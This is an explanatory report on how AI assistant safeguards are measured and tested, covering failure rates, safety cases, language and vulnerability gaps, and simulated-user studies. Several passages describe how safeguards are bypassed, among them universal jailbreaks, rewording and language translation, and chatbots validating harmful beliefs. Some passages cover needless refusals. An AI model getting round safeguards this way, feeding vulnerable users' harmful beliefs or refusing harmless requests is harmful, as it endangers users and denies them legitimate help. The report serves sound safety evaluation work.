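# Monitoring and evaluating AI assistant safeguards for individual users and for society

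## What safeguards are and why individuals and society need separate checks

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text. People bring these assistants homework, computer code, medical worries, political questions and, sometimes, thoughts of suicide or plans to hurt someone. A safeguard is anything meant to stop an assistant from harming the user or other people. Companies use five broad kinds, usually several at once.

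- Trained behaviour is what the model itself has learned to do. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that would help someone commit violence, while still answering historical and factual questions about it, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).
- Input and output filters check what the user sends and what the model writes. Many rely on classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt in the middle of the conversation, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains.
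- Product limits restrict who may use the assistant, or how. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18 and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.
- Account enforcement acts on the user. When OpenAI finds that someone has used ChatGPT to plan violence, it can close the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones.
- Human review brings in trained staff. OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged message together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or pass it up for deeper investigation.

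Each kind of safeguard has known weaknesses. Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes "defence-in-depth", in which a developer stacks several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If a model wrongly answers 5% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 10% of dangerous answers, 0.5% of the requests would get through, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. But a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. The same report lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

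### The basic measures

Most of that evidence consists of counts. Prevalence is the share of all users, conversations or messages that show a given sign or behaviour, such as the share of conversations with signs of suicidal intent. Those are the relevant conversations for a safeguard against self-harm, meaning the ones in which it should act. Its failure rate is the share of relevant conversations in which it fails to act as it should. A grader, who may be a person or a model, judges each reply against a written standard to decide whether the safeguard failed.

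Three more measures describe how well a classifier identifies the cases it is meant to flag. Recall is the share of those cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

A classifier can have high recall and specificity but low precision, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations show suicidal intent, a prevalence of 0.1%. A classifier with 90% recall finds 900 of them and misses 100. With 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. Precision is this low because suicidal intent is rare in these conversations. At a prevalence of 10%, the same classifier would have a precision of about 91%.

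Failure rates need similar care, because each one applies only to the conversations on which it was measured. When OpenAI published results on mental-health conversations in October 2025, it warned that it had made the tests hard on purpose and that the error rates did not represent the average conversation users have with a released assistant. A failure rate is hard to interpret without a description of the sample, so evaluators choose which settings to sample before they begin testing.

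### Three layers of evaluation

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show whether anyone was harmed, because an assistant can give a false answer that nobody believes or a true one that misleads. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes evaluating AI systems at three layers, each adding more of the context in which people use them. The first layer is capability, which covers what the system and its parts produce. The second is human interaction, which covers what happens to the people who use the system. The third is systemic impact, which covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

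The paper also draws on safety engineering. Engineers who worked with hazardous materials used to examine each component for ways it could fail, then judge the whole system by the sum of those assessments. This works poorly where people and software interact freely, because the interaction itself can cause harm.

Misinformation is their main example. At the capability layer, a tester measures how often a model states falsehoods. One benchmark they cite, TruthfulQA, uses questions designed to elicit false answers that are common in human writing. But counting false statements is a poor way to measure deception. A realistic video of a cat scuba diving, for example, is false but deceives almost no one. Whether people are misled depends on who they are, why they are using the system and whether the product clearly marks synthetic content. At the second layer, testers therefore need experiments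 that measure what people believe after seeing the output.

The third layer concerns whether public knowledge or trust in shared media suffers. That depends on things outside the product, such as how people share news and how strong fact-checking institutions are. Researchers can forecast these effects before release, but Weidinger and colleagues argue that researchers can measure them only after enough people have used the system for long enough.

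A safeguard can succeed at one layer and do damage at another. For example, a label on synthetic content may warn readers off a fake image, as its designers hoped. But Weidinger and colleagues point to evidence of an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items may make readers find the unlabelled ones more believable, whether or not they are true. A test that showed people only labelled images would miss this effect and record a success.

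The layers overlap, and testers can take them in any order. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), which summarises the survey that accompanied the framework, reported that 85.6% of the evaluations found tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. It also suggested dividing the work among model developers, who know most about capability, the companies that build applications, which can best observe users, and outside bodies, which have the expertise to study economies and societies. The proposal is sensible, though it leaves systemic impact to the people with the least access to the product's data.

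### The evaluation gap

Weidinger and colleagues called this imbalance the "context gap", one of three evaluation gaps that their survey found. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) described an "evaluation gap" in attempts to understand assistants, because existing methods concentrate on the model and can miss the ways an assistant falls short as part of a larger system of people and institutions. They found that adequate tests for manipulation and for inappropriate relationships between users and assistants were scarce or missing. This is partly because there is no agreed way to quantify "well-being", and partly because studies with human participants take time, skill in experimental design and ethical review, while a benchmark runs automatically.

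Gabriel and colleagues accept that a model's output can show early signs of some later harms. For example, if a model claims to have preferences or a family history, users may be more inclined to treat it as a person. Testers can check for such claims before release at little expense, but finding out whether users really form attachments still requires studying users.

Later work suggests that the gap has narrowed little. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 developers' reports issued with new models and 248 sources published after release. They scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The scores measure how much the evaluators disclosed, not whether their methods were sound. The study excluded effects on people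 and society, so the thin reporting it found concerns properties of the models themselves, which developers are best placed to test. By contrast, capability evaluations are "almost ubiquitous", though of greatly varying rigour, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" in a second sense, to mean the distance between benchmark results and real-world usefulness or risk. OpenAI described an example in July 2026. During limited, monitored internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had seen. A developer could close this gap completely, by predicting every reply its model would give, and still not know how those replies affect the people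 who read them.

### From one reply to a whole population

The layers describe what to study, but a tester also has to choose a unit to count, usually the reply, the conversation, the person or the population. A safeguard that passes on one unit can still fail on the next.

Single replies are the easiest to grade. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that carried clear risk, and in 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns. The two test sets differ, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of longer conversations. A comparison with the older Opus 4.1, which scored 97.2% on single messages and 56% on the longer scenarios, is more informative. Anyone who looked only at single replies would have thought the two models nearly equal, despite the 30-percentage-point gap between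 them in longer conversations.

OpenAI gave a partial explanation in August 2025, saying that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that fixed sets of test prompts cannot capture harms that build up through sustained interaction.

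A person may be at risk of harming themselves or others even if each of their conversations looks acceptable on its own. They may hint at an intention to harm in one conversation and ask for related information in another, where the request looks ordinary. To address this, OpenAI built "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious warning signs into later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These figures don't show how often responses were still unsafe.

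Whether a safeguard is adequate also depends on the user. In a March 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, credited Claude with offering crisis resources when users signalled self-harm. It still advised teenagers against using Claude for emotional support, because the assistant could not reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to a person.

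Then there is simple repetition. Suppose a safeguard fails in 0.1% of relevant conversations, and that one user has 300 such conversations a year, perhaps because they talk about an eating disorder on most evenings. If each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in the year is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{300}\approx 0.26,$$

or about 26%. A safeguard that works 99.9% of the time will fail roughly one in four of these users within a year.

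Failures may not be independent, though, because they may depend on lasting traits such as a person's language, way of writing or habit of holding very long conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. If 1% of users instead face a failure rate of 10% and everyone else faces none, the average is still 0.1%. For a million users with 300 relevant conversations each, the two cases compare as follows.

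| | Same risk for every user | All failures among 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failures in a year | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Users with at least one failure | about 259,000 | about 10,000 |
| Failures per affected user | about 1.2 | about 30 |

In the second case, the assistant fails far fewer people, but it fails each of them every couple of weeks. The overall failure rate is the same in both cases, so only counting failures by user distinguishes them. Counting by user requires linking each person's conversations, which reduces their privacy. Gabriel and colleagues raise the same conflict over measuring well-being.

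Some harms to a population don't show up in any single conversation. Suppose ten million voters ask one assistant about a referendum. Each gets a polite, accurate answer that gives slightly more room to one side's arguments, and a grader passes every reply. If the slant changes the vote of one reader in a hundred, 100,000 people switch in the same direction. If the voters had each asked a friend instead, the friends' leanings would have differed and partly cancelled out. Weidinger and colleagues describe both effects too small to detect in individual interactions and "algorithmic monocultures", in which widespread reliance on the same systems makes what people know and create more alike.

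A study of individual users could easily miss a small shift in opinion. To detect a one-percentage-point shift on an evenly divided question, under the usual statistical conventions, an experiment needs roughly 40,000 people in each of two groups. A tester would do better to start by comparing how much space the assistant gives each side across thousands of answers. Finding out whether public opinion then shifts requires separate studies of whole populations, including people who never use the assistant.

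## Stating what a safeguard must achieve and in which contexts

Suppose a developer says that its assistant is safe for distressed users. Nobody can test that as it stands, because it leaves open what the assistant should do, for whom, and how often it may fail. A testable claim settles five things before testing begins:

1. the behaviour that the safeguard must produce or prevent
2. the people it covers
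3. the contexts in which it must work
4. the failure rate that the evaluator will tolerate
5. the confidence that the evidence must give that the true rate is within that limit

The behaviour is often the hardest part to define. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from what people in a particular setting worry about. In its example, school staff fear over-reliance on a classroom chatbot. The evaluators restate that fear as a behaviour they could observe: teachers and students deferring their own decisions to the chatbot. They then design tests for that behaviour, for instance by looking for changes in how people review the chatbot's material.

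### A claim about self-harm

Clinicians expect a self-harm safeguard to do more than refuse the request or give a hotline number. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 test conversations written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors, requires an assistant to recognise distress, respond with measured empathy, calm the situation without endorsing harm, and connect the person to human help available where they live. A clinically poor refusal can discourage someone from seeking help at all, and a hotline number doesn't make up for an otherwise bad reply. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), the evaluators flagged a reply to a simulated teenage girl for validating harmful beliefs, even though the reply also gave two crisis lines.

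Even "refers the user to help" is too loose. The coding scheme in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) separates replies that name a specific service from those that only mention a type of help, and urgent referrals from mere invitations. Practitioners also disagree about what a good reply is. When Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *VEILED-SH*, tested replies to indirect expressions of distress, the same replies scored differently depending on which reference policy they used. A claim therefore has to say whose standard applies. With that settled, a full claim might read:

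> When a user aged 13 or over expresses suicidal intent, directly or indirectly, the assistant acknowledges the distress, asks about immediate danger, gives no information about suicide methods, does not endorse the wish to die, and names a crisis service in the user's country. These requirements apply to text and voice chats of any length, in five listed languages, with memory on or off, in the developer's own app and in other companies' products. In each combination of these contexts, the assistant fails in at most 1 in 10,000 relevant conversations, with 95% confidence.

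Missing any one of the five elements counts as a failure. The claim covers only the five languages, so a school or a regulator can see where the developer has offered no assurance.

### A claim about misuse

People in distress rarely probe an assistant for weaknesses, so an average failure rate describes their risk fairly well. But someone who wants help building a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works. A filter that stops 999 of 1,000 typical harmful requests has a failure rate of 0.1%. If an attacker finds a wording that gets through every time, the failure rate becomes close to 100% for that attacker and anyone they share the wording with.

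The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls an attack that works across many harmful requests a "universal jailbreak". Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that by December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested, but that the time required had increased. Experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system and more than 7 hours from another released six months later. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that the institute's testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

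Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to turn such times into an estimate of risk. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team, a group of people who attack the system on the developer's behalf, tries to get them answered. The evaluators plot the number of requests answered against the hours spent. They don't ban a tester whose account would have been closed, but add to the clock the time needed to obtain a new one. They then compare the result with estimates of how long would-be attackers are prepared to persist. If 100 people would spend 300 hours on an attack but only 40 would spend 400, a safeguard that raises the time needed from 300 to 400 hours stops 60 of them. The matching claim, with invented figures except for the definition of the attacker, might be:

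> A person with little or no experience in biology and less than $30,000 to spend needs at least 100 hours of work to get useful answers to most of a fixed set of weapons-related requests. This applies in any language and to every product or interface that gives access to the model. At most 1 in 20 such people would succeed sooner, with 95% confidence.

One in 20 is a generous tolerance, because a single successful attacker can publish the method. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching after release, including on social media and black markets. The hours also depend on the attackers' tools. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked as complete a goal of building an automated method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. A figure based on people working by hand may be a poor guide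 to an attacker with a similar tool.

The two kinds of claim can overlap. A suicidal user who is determined to learn about methods may also try one wording after another, so the part of the self-harm claim that covers such users may need its own figure for the effort required to get past the safeguard.

### The grid of contexts

The third part of a claim is easiest to handle as a grid in which each cell is one combination of contexts. The values below are examples.

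| Dimension | Values | Why a safeguard might work differently |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili | Training data, idioms and crisis services differ |
| Age group | 13–17, 18–64, 65 and over | The same advice carries different risks |
| Conversation length | up to 5 messages, 6–50, over 50 | Safety training can weaken in long chats |
| Memory of past chats | off, on | Earlier chats may reveal a danger that the current one doesn't |
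| Medium | text, voice | Developers may have tested speech less |
| Product | developer's app, another company's product | The other company may change instructions or filters |
| Mode | chat, agent | An agent can act as well as answer |

Multiplying the number of values gives 720 cells. Leaving agents to a separate claim halves that to 360.

Researchers have studied some rows far more than others. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found little or no coverage of audio in most areas of risk. The product row poses a different problem because a developer may be unable to see conversations in other companies' products. *EMPATH* (2026) argues for testing the whole system as users meet it, including the software around the model. It focuses on Mexican Spanish, where crisis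 services and indirect ways of expressing distress differ from those in English.

A grid can also omit a context entirely. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in its contractors' exchanges with its models, a gap the company disclosed in August 2026. Testing every product sold to customers would not have uncovered this, which is why the misuse claim above is worded to cover "anyone".

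### How much safeguards vary by language

Safeguards don't work equally well in every context, so results from one can't stand for the rest. Early evidence suggested a large and simple gap between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in 2023 that translating harmful English prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate at which they got past one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

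Recent tests show smaller gaps that are harder to predict. In Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, government institutes from nine jurisdictions tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages. Results in other languages were mostly worse than in English, by no more than roughly 10–15% on average, but some differences were larger. When testers tried to override the models' instructions, at least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages. The institutes ran most tests only once, so small differences may be noise.

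Safeguards are sometimes weakest in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations (particular models at particular settings). Twenty-two of them failed most often in English. Across xAI's Grok models, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers found that Grok misunderstanding the prompts in other languages explained very little of the gap. A developer that assumed these models' safeguards failed more often in other languages than in English would have been wrong.

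### How much safety depends on the user

The same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models account for this. A simulated user mentions a serious constraint, such as a severe allergy, then asks some trivia questions, and finally asks for advice on an activity that the constraint makes dangerous. The test has five scenarios with 337 cases each. Ten models, now old, passed 75.1% of cases on average when only the user's wishes were involved. The average fell to 43.2% when three other people were keen on the dangerous activity. It fell much less when the three people had unrelated preferences, so the models had trouble weighing safety against what others wanted.

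A second approach keeps the reply fixed and changes the information given to the grader. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from three leading models and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. The advice scored about 5, or "safe", when the grader had no information about the user, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the grader had a profile of a highly vulnerable user. The researchers then added as many as five facts about the user to the original question so that the assistant could adapt, but this did not close the gap.

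Those users were invented, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same scale to 15,555 real health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When the grader saw each conversation in isolation, about one in five contained a high-risk reply. That share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the grader also saw what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for that person. With that context, fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest.

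The graders in both studies were language models, and no clinicians checked their grades, so the exact rates are uncertain. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also scored each conversation by its worst reply, which makes long conversations more likely to count as high-risk. The increase from adding context is stronger evidence because it comes from grading the same replies twice. It is also a reason to include memory in the grid. Age is a poor substitute for this kind of vulnerability, but adding three levels of vulnerability would expand the grid from 360 cells to 1,080.

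### How many conversations a claim needs

The last two parts of a claim, the tolerated rate and the confidence, determine how much testing each cell requires. Suppose a safeguard's true failure rate is $p$ and an evaluator runs $n$ independent conversations. The chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

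$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the "rule of three", if an evaluator sees no failures in 300 conversations, the failure rate is probably below 1%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs 30,000 conversations without a failure. Doing this for each of 360 cells takes 10.8 million conversations.

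A large developer could afford to generate and grade that many conversations by machine. At an assumed five cents each, they would cost $540,000 for every new model. People could not check them all, because at five minutes each that would take 900,000 hours. By the same rule, supporting a limit of 1 in 20 for the misuse claim requires a red team of about 60 testers who each work for 100 hours without success.

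Requiring no failures in 30,000 conversations can also reject safeguards that meet the claim. A safeguard that fails once in 20,000 conversations, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of passing. The evaluator could instead allow one failure in about 47,000 conversations, or two in about 63,000, but has to choose in advance, because adding conversations only after a failure would give a bad safeguard extra chances to pass.

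Grading errors matter more as the tolerated failure rate falls. If the grader misses half of all failures, a run of 30,000 replies with no recorded failures supports an upper limit of only 2 in 10,000. If it wrongly fails one good reply in 1,000, the same run will produce about 30 false alarms that people must check. Vij and colleagues found that their model grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Errors that frequent would far outnumber real failures occurring at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

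### Testing with fewer conversations

Evaluators can reduce the total number of test conversations by setting looser limits where failures would do less harm. Suppose 36 of the 360 cells, perhaps those involving teenagers and long chats, keep the limit of 1 in 10,000, and the others get a limit of 1 in 1,000. The total falls from 10.8 million conversations to about 2.05 million. But the resulting claim is ten times weaker for everyone in the other 324 cells, who may include most speakers of less common languages.

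Pooling similar cells reduces testing further but can hide a bad cell. If ten cells share 30,000 conversations equally and none contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for the group but only 1 in 1,000 for each cell. One cell could account for all the failures, just as a small group of users can. A statistical model can do better by learning how cells resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues built one that could tell safe from unsafe replies fairly well in a language whose results it had never seen. It scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.940 when its data included every language. Such predictions can help evaluators decide where to look next, but they don't establish that failures in the unseen language are as rare as 1 in 10,000.

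Another option is to stop testing a cell once its result is clear. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes optstop, a tool that does this. In trials reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping*, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% with little effect on the scores. Those trials used ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science. Optstop would cut a smaller share of runs in tests of a good safeguard, because such safeguards fail less than 1% of the time and the tool is designed to require more data for events that rare.

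The most efficient approach is to look for the worst cells first, because disproving a claim takes far less work than supporting it. If a cell has a failure rate of 1%, 300 conversations have a 95% chance of exposing it. Screening all 360 cells this way takes 108,000 conversations, about a hundredth of the full total. The developer can then repair the cells that fail before starting the long runs. Screening every cell is safer than guessing which are worst, because English and fitness advice both proved unexpectedly risky.

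### Who sets the tolerated rate

Statistics can show whether a safeguard meets a limit of one failure in 10,000 conversations, but not whether that limit is acceptable. With a million relevant conversations a week, it allows 100 failures. Rauh and colleagues point out that any verdict of "safe enough" rests on a value judgement. SCAI's 2023 *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a list of questions from a conference in Singapore, includes the question of who should set the standard of adequacy for each sector, which still has no general answer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that established safety standards require an organisation to set its safety goals and criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, but most standards for AI predate general-purpose models.

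Developers largely set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for two kinds of danger, one of which is biological and chemical weapons. A threshold may need to change as evidence improves, but a company that both sets the threshold and reports on meeting it has a conflict of interest. Publishing the threshold before the test results would at least let outsiders see whether the company changed it afterwards.

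An assistant can meet a strict limit on failures by refusing too much. Suppose ten million harmless conversations a week touch on suicide, perhaps because a nurse is checking a dose or a novelist is writing a scene. Refusing 1 in 200 would mean 50,000 needless refusals a week. Each safeguard therefore needs a second claim that limits needless refusals, tested on the same grid. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless prompts too often in scripts that are rare in training data, while others missed unsafe replies. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same safety verdict across languages.

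### Joining the claims in a safety case

Even when a system passes every test, the conclusion that it is safe depends on assumptions that no single test covers, such as whether the test conversations resemble real ones. A safety case is a structured argument that states these assumptions alongside the evidence. Engineers start with a broad claim that a system is safe enough for a given use, then break it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses a similar form. Its argument about models acting against their developers' intentions has eight numbered claims, several of which are divided further.

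In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. This claim depends on several others: that the harmful requests are representative, that the red team is more capable than the novices it stands in for, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the safeguards stay in place after release. Evidence like Anthropic's contractor exchanges would undermine the last claim, no matter how well the filters had performed in testing.

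Writing the argument out also shows how doubt accumulates. If a conclusion needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is only about 77%. Some of the five will not be supported by a statistical test. For example, experts have to judge whether the requests are representative, and a critic of the safety case would do well to examine that claim first.

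In the argument by Clymer and colleagues, the developer also forecasts risk a month ahead and commits to strengthening the safeguards, or restricting access, before the forecast crosses the threshold. A self-harm safety case could include the same kind of commitment for each cell. If the safeguards failed a test on voice conversations with teenagers in one language, the developer would switch off voice for those users until the safeguards passed a new test.

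## Testing safeguards before release

To test a claim like the one about self-harm, evaluators write down what separates a good reply from a bad one, assemble conversations for the model to answer, and find graders to judge the replies. They then check the graders' judgments against those of experts and report the results for each context. Their choices in these steps can change a score by tens of percentage points.

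### Writing a standard for replies

Some standards compare a reply with what a competent professional would have written. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated a chatbot's answer acceptable if it was as good as a written answer from a board-certified doctor in the relevant specialty, and problematic if it was worse. They tagged each problematic answer with the reason. An answer was unsafe if a patient could be harmed when they or a carer acted on it. One example was advice to take salty broth during an illness, which could hurt a week-old baby. An answer could also be problematic because the chatbot had not asked a necessary question, for instance if it gave advice on bleeding without asking whether the patient had been through menopause.

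Other standards are checklists. OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, penalises unsafe content only if clinicians listed it in advance for that question. Draelos and colleagues object that bad medical advice can take practically limitless forms, so such a list misses most of them. However, two graders using the same list are more likely to agree.

A standard also needs to separate accuracy from safety. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework from Google (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), points out that a factually correct reply can be dangerous if its details would help someone hurt themselves. A reply can also be accurate and safe but too complicated for the patient to use.

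Testers also have to decide how much of a conversation to judge at once. In 26 interviews for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts reviewed snippets of young people's real conversations with AI companions. Parents rated a single mention of suicide or a flirtatious line as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm. A standard written by only one of these groups would probably fail conversations that the other would pass.

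### Choosing the conversations

The cheapest test material is a fixed list of prompts. Draelos and colleagues used 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and sent each one to four chatbots with nothing added. Anyone can repeat a test like this on a new model and compare the scores. But fixed lists become less reliable over time. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that the questions can end up in a model's training data, and then a high score may show only that the model was trained on them.

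When experts write the test cases, clinicians can decide on the right response before anyone sees the model's output. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, used 390 mental-health prompts. Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. The other 189 could reveal needless referrals. For example, none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them.

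Experts can't write a test case for every situation, so they need a way to choose. Google's framework starts from "critical user journeys", which describe who is using the assistant, what they want and the steps they take to get it. For someone checking symptoms, the main danger is that the assistant fails to flag one that needs urgent care, so many of the cases should include such a symptom. The testers also write cases for likely misuse.

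A test that stops after a single reply will miss some harms, however well experts write the prompts. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Harm can be "compositional", meaning each reply looks benign but repeating the pattern does damage. For example, reassuring an anxious user forty times in an evening may worsen the anxiety, even though reassuring them once is kind. Harm can also be "emergent", meaning the behaviour appears only after several turns. Models, for instance, tend to express emotion or selfhood much more in later replies than in the opening one.

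Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend interactive tests, which follow a conversation as it develops or measure how it affects the user. They still see a role for cheaper tests. If experiments with people show that a behaviour does harm, testers can then check a model's replies for it without recruiting anyone.

### Simulated users over many turns

It would be unethical to have people with psychosis use a chatbot to see whether it makes them worse, so many researchers have a language model play the user instead.

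Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 such conversations with nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They created 30 user characters by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to endorse a distorted belief, approve a risky plan or become a close companion. Each character talked to each model three times. A conversation ran for up to ten exchanges and ended early if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. A third model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental-health risk.

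Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly for users with mania or psychosis. Those users also received the most concerning replies overall, while users with obsessive-compulsive disorder received the least concerning. As a check, the researchers simulated healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly safer. Some conversations never became risky. Others worsened gradually, became risky early and stayed that way, or became risky and then recovered. A tester who read only the last reply would mistake a conversation that had recovered for one that had been safe throughout.

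The researchers also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more for concern, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in a copy of the conversation that kept the original reply. The effect is small on a ten-point scale, but it is better evidence that early replies affect later ones than the rising scores alone. The simulated user had instructions to steer towards a failure, so scores may have risen partly because the user pushed harder.

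Those instructions also make the scores hard to translate into risk for real people. Thirty characters can't represent the variety of people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health, which is why Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor". But most people with depression aren't trying to make a chatbot fail, so their average risk could well be lower than these scores suggest. The researchers also tested the models through developers' programming interfaces, which lack some of the instructions, filters and memory found in consumer products.

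The ranking of the models also calls for some caution, because Anthropic's own models played the user and graded the replies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, average score for concerning behaviour at 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below 3.02, and the researchers concluded that favouritism could not explain Claude's lead. But they repeated the test only for Claude. GPT-5 might have graded the other models more leniently too, or been less effective in the role of user.

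A simulation is useful only if its users are believable. The clinicians who reviewed these conversations gave 80% of the exchanges one of the top two ratings for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar automated test, VERA-MH, in which simulated users disclose different levels of suicide risk. In that study, clinicians had mixed views of how realistic the users were and how well they conveyed the intended level of risk.

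### Adversarial tests

The *Nature Medicine* study used simulated users for a mild form of adversarial testing, in which someone tries to make a safeguard fail. The researchers barred the simulated users from asking directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so that any failure would come from how the chatbot handled a vulnerable person. Tests of safeguards against misuse allow such direct requests.

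Human red teams, unlike a fixed list of prompts, can change their approach as a conversation unfolds. But they are slow and hard to standardise, and Weilnhammer and colleagues note that testers may settle into stereotyped strategies that don't resemble real conversations. An automated adversary can run hundreds of conversations under the same instructions, but they may all repeat one model's habits.

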